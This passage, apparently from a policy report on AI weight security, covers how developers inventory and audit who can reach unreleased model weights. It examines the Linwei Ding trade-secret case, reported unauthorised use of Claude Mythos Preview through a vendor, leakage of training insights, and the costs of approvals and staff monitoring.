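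All this evidence comes from government offices and may not apply to AI developers. A developer has fewer people to track and can spend more on security. But it grows quickly, depends on other companies' data centres, and has no inspector general who can publish a report without its permission. The agencies' failures are most useful as a list of things to test for.

### Who audits AI developers?

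Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest frontier developers. The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. This text is earlier than the version the governor signed. It requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material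 deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

The text doesn't mention access records, but its requirements cover them indirectly. As in California, a developer's published framework must cover how it protects unreleased weights, including from insiders. To check that protection, the auditor would almost certainly need to ask who the insiders are, and she can see all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require her to read sensitive records on its premises and forbid her to copy them. Those restrictions are sensible for an access list because it would help a thief choose a target.

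Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The redaction rules are much like California's. The state's copies of unredacted reports and the auditor's working papers are exempt from freedom of information requests.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't amount to a yearly audit. The Commission could demand to see the register of weight locations and the six-monthly audits of authorisations that signatories of the EU code promise. Evaluating a model would mostly show what it can do, which doesn't help establish who can copy it.

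The outside auditors or evaluators promised in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could examine access records if a company included those records in the review. No law requires a company to include them or to publish the findings. No results about access to weights appear to be public yet under the accord or the EU's powers, and the Illinois audits haven't begun.

When auditors do begin testing these controls, what they can verify will depend largely on what each developer has promised. If a developer's framework promises only "regular review", an auditor can confirm that a review took place, and perhaps that it was more than a formality. If the developer instead commits to reviewing every weight holder each quarter and being able to cut any of them off within ten minutes, the auditor can check the full list, run a drill and report how long the cutoff took.

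## What can an accurate inventory not prevent?

Suppose a developer passes all of these tests. Its list of the 21 people who can reach a weight store is complete, all 21 have current approvals, and a drill shows that the company can cut off any of them within ten minutes.

One of the 21 people on the list could still copy the model, because the company has given her permission to open it. In its 2025 security standard, Anthropic did not promise to stop insiders like her. An outsider could use a working credential that belongs to someone on the list, and the log would show the rightful holder's name. Someone who leaves could keep copies they made earlier or remember how the company trained its model. The company can't revoke either, as it could a credential that still worked after they left.

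### What Linwei Ding was allowed to open

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential documents about the company's AI systems. The most detailed account is the US Department of Justice's superseding indictment of February 2025, which sets out prosecutors' allegations. A jury has since convicted him of theft, and he is appealing.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. It restricted the documents in question to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. An access review would have given Google no reason to remove him, and his manager could honestly have confirmed his access every quarter.

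The documents described Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. None of the indictment's seven categories of trade secret covers model weights.

From 21 May 2022, Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his company MacBook. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The indictment says this helped him evade immediate detection. That is plausible because a program that looks for known company files may not recognise the same text in a new PDF.

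By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files, or about three a day on average. An alarm set at 50 uploads in a day might never have sounded. If he had spread the uploads evenly, an alarm set at 100 uploads to a personal account in a quarter would have sounded after about five weeks.

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined Rongshu's meetings with investors there. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about either company.

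### A borrowed badge and a signed statement

Google kept a database of badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication records. Software and analysts checked it for signs of trouble. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system would produce an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team.

On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at his American office. The indictment doesn't mention any location alert for those days. Google found out on about 29 December, when investigators watched footage from the entrance camera.

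On 2 December, Linwei Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account, and Google detected this within six days. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the 1,000 earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the Justice Department said he also downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left Google.

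He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history. Google discovered the first uploads only during that search, about 19 months after they began. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

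| What Ding did | What could have caught it | Limits of that control |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded PDFs to a personal account | A block on personal accounts, or a running total for each employee | He could have photographed his screen |
| Worked for a Chinese start-up | A duty to report outside work, backed by searches of public records | His contract already banned conflicting work |
| Had a colleague scan his badge | Comparing badge scans with camera images and login locations | It means watching every employee more closely |
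| Signed a false deletion statement | Searching his past uploads before accepting it | Google would still need his consent or a court order to search the account |
| Downloaded the files to his own computer | None of Google's access controls | The files had already left its network |
| Resigned | Removing his access that day | Most of the copying had ended nearly eight months earlier |

Google's best opportunity to stop Ding was probably on 8 December. It knew that he had sent files to a personal account, and it had logs of his earlier activity. A full search that week would probably have revealed the 1,000 files before he downloaded them to his own computer. Any confirmed improper upload should prompt a search of everything the person has sent out, however good their explanation.

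### Guilty of theft but not espionage

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors at the trial counted more than 500 files, about half the number in the indictment.

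In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for the offence. Ding's appeal continues, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling.

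The judge's August order called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The August description is more worrying for a security team, because a disorganised thief using a note-taking app went undetected for more than a year.

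### Mythos Preview and the vendor's environment

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it.

Bloomberg based its account on one unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That person said the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity purposes. The Next Web describes the forum as a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the group gained access partly because one member worked for an outside contractor.

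Anthropic confirmed only that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It said it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. These reports don't establish whether the contractor shared a login, lost control of one or helped in some other way.

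If Bloomberg's account is right, an accurate inventory might have shown nothing wrong. It would have listed the vendor's environment and the contractor's approved access, and the group's requests could have looked like the vendor's ordinary work. The vendor could make such misuse harder by giving each worker a separate login that works only on a company device. Anthropic could look for accounts that connect from several places at once or are active when the contractor is off duty.

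### Using a model is different from having its weights

None of these reports claims that the group obtained the weights of Mythos Preview. The difference determines what the developer can still do.

| | An outsider can query the model | An outsider has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer end the access? | Yes, by disabling the account or the vendor's connection | No |
| Do the safeguards on its servers still work? | Yes, although the outsider may find ways around them | No |
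| Can it see what the outsider does? | Usually, if it logs the requests | No |
| What does the outsider keep after a cut-off? | The answers, and anything built with them | The whole model |

Unauthorised use can still do lasting harm. Someone who finds a serious software flaw with the model's help still knows about it after losing access. A rival can also collect many of the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale. The imitation isn't a copy of the weights and may lack some of the original's abilities.

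A developer should therefore count the people who can query an unreleased model separately from those who can copy it. Thousands of people at partner companies might be able to query the model, but it would be a much bigger problem if that many people could copy it.

### What a leaver can remember

Some departing employees take files with them. U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors showed that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected Google server, and said he "took a trade secret on his way out the door". Other employees need no files because they know how the company builds its models.

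RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights explains why they are so hard to contain. An engineer can run a model without looking at its weights, so a company can keep them on a few servers behind an interface. But she has to understand a training method to use it, and the company can't delete what she remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that insights can leak through conversations, conference talks or screens that visitors can see. The experts they consulted thought attacks through people and weak internal procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

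Limits on outbound data don't help much against document theft either. The prosecution's evidence against Ding included more than 2,000 pages. If each page contained 3 kilobytes of text, 2,000 pages would total 6 megabytes and take about five seconds to send at 10 megabits per second. A one-terabyte model would take more than nine days at the same speed.

The knowledge an engineer takes to a new employer can be very valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years behind would need about eight times as much computing power to match the leader. A single engineer is unlikely to know every improvement behind that gap, and the new employer would still have to make those improvements work on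 its own systems.

Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so securing the weights also helps protect those methods. Beyond that, a company has to limit what employees learn before they leave. If a training process has five secret parts and most engineers know only one, a typical departing engineer can reveal only that part. But someone has to combine the parts, and that person's resignation would matter much more.

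### The cost in time and attention

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the lower insight security levels add little work, since they resemble good industry practice. They think levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how a company operates, and may involve restricting researchers' travel and communication and having them work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping. They also expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because the restrictions affect ordinary conversations and documents. These are expert judgements, not measurements of lost research time.

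Time spent waiting for access approvals could add up. If 50 researchers need access to weights throughout a 40-hour week and each grant lasts four hours, they make 500 requests a week. If each request takes ten minutes to approve and nobody can do other work while waiting, the company loses about 83 hours a week, or roughly two researchers' full-time work. Five approvers would each have 20 requests a day.

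| Arrangement | Requests per week | Requests per approver per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people, four-hour grants | 500 | 20 |
| 50 people, one-week grants | 50 | 2 |
| 10 people with four-hour grants, 40 using a restricted interface | 100 | 4 |

Shorter grants give a thief less time, but they also give approvers more requests to approve. Someone who says yes 20 times a day has little reason to expect the next request to be bad. NIST's warning about people who approve AI agents' requests without thinking applies here too, and habit may partly explain why Groll's reviewers kept almost everything.

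The restricted interface looks like the best of the three arrangements, because it keeps the grants short and gives approvers time to read each request. For research that still needs direct access, the company would have to choose the ten people based on what their work requires, and give others temporary access when a project needs it.

### Watching the staff

Google's database of badge scans and logins covered honest employees as well as Ding, and catching his badge trick would have required even more surveillance. Such monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a company monitors 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest employees each month. It would flag about 20 innocent people. Even if it also caught the thief, only about one in 21 people flagged would be guilty.

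If the company closely monitored only the 21 people who can access the weights, it would expect about one false alarm every five months. Investigators could look into each alarm properly, and everyone else could work with less surveillance. Ding wouldn't have been in that group if he had access only to design documents, so a company that also wants to protect its insights has to monitor more people or accept more risk.

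Monitoring can also discourage employees from speaking up. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has had a similar effect. A company could reduce this harm by telling employees what it records, who can see the records and how long it keeps them.

### A list of people worth attacking

An access inventory names the people a spy would most like to bribe, blackmail or hack. There is little direct evidence that attackers have used inventories this way, but they do value similar information. In CISA's state government case, for example, details of the organisation's users appeared on a dark web market.

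An organization can restrict who reads the inventory, but if the restriction is too tight, staff on duty outside working hours can't find out what to revoke. A workable compromise is to let duty staff look up one person at a time, log every search, and require two people to approve an export of the whole list. Managers could see only their own teams' entries, but auditors would still need the full list.
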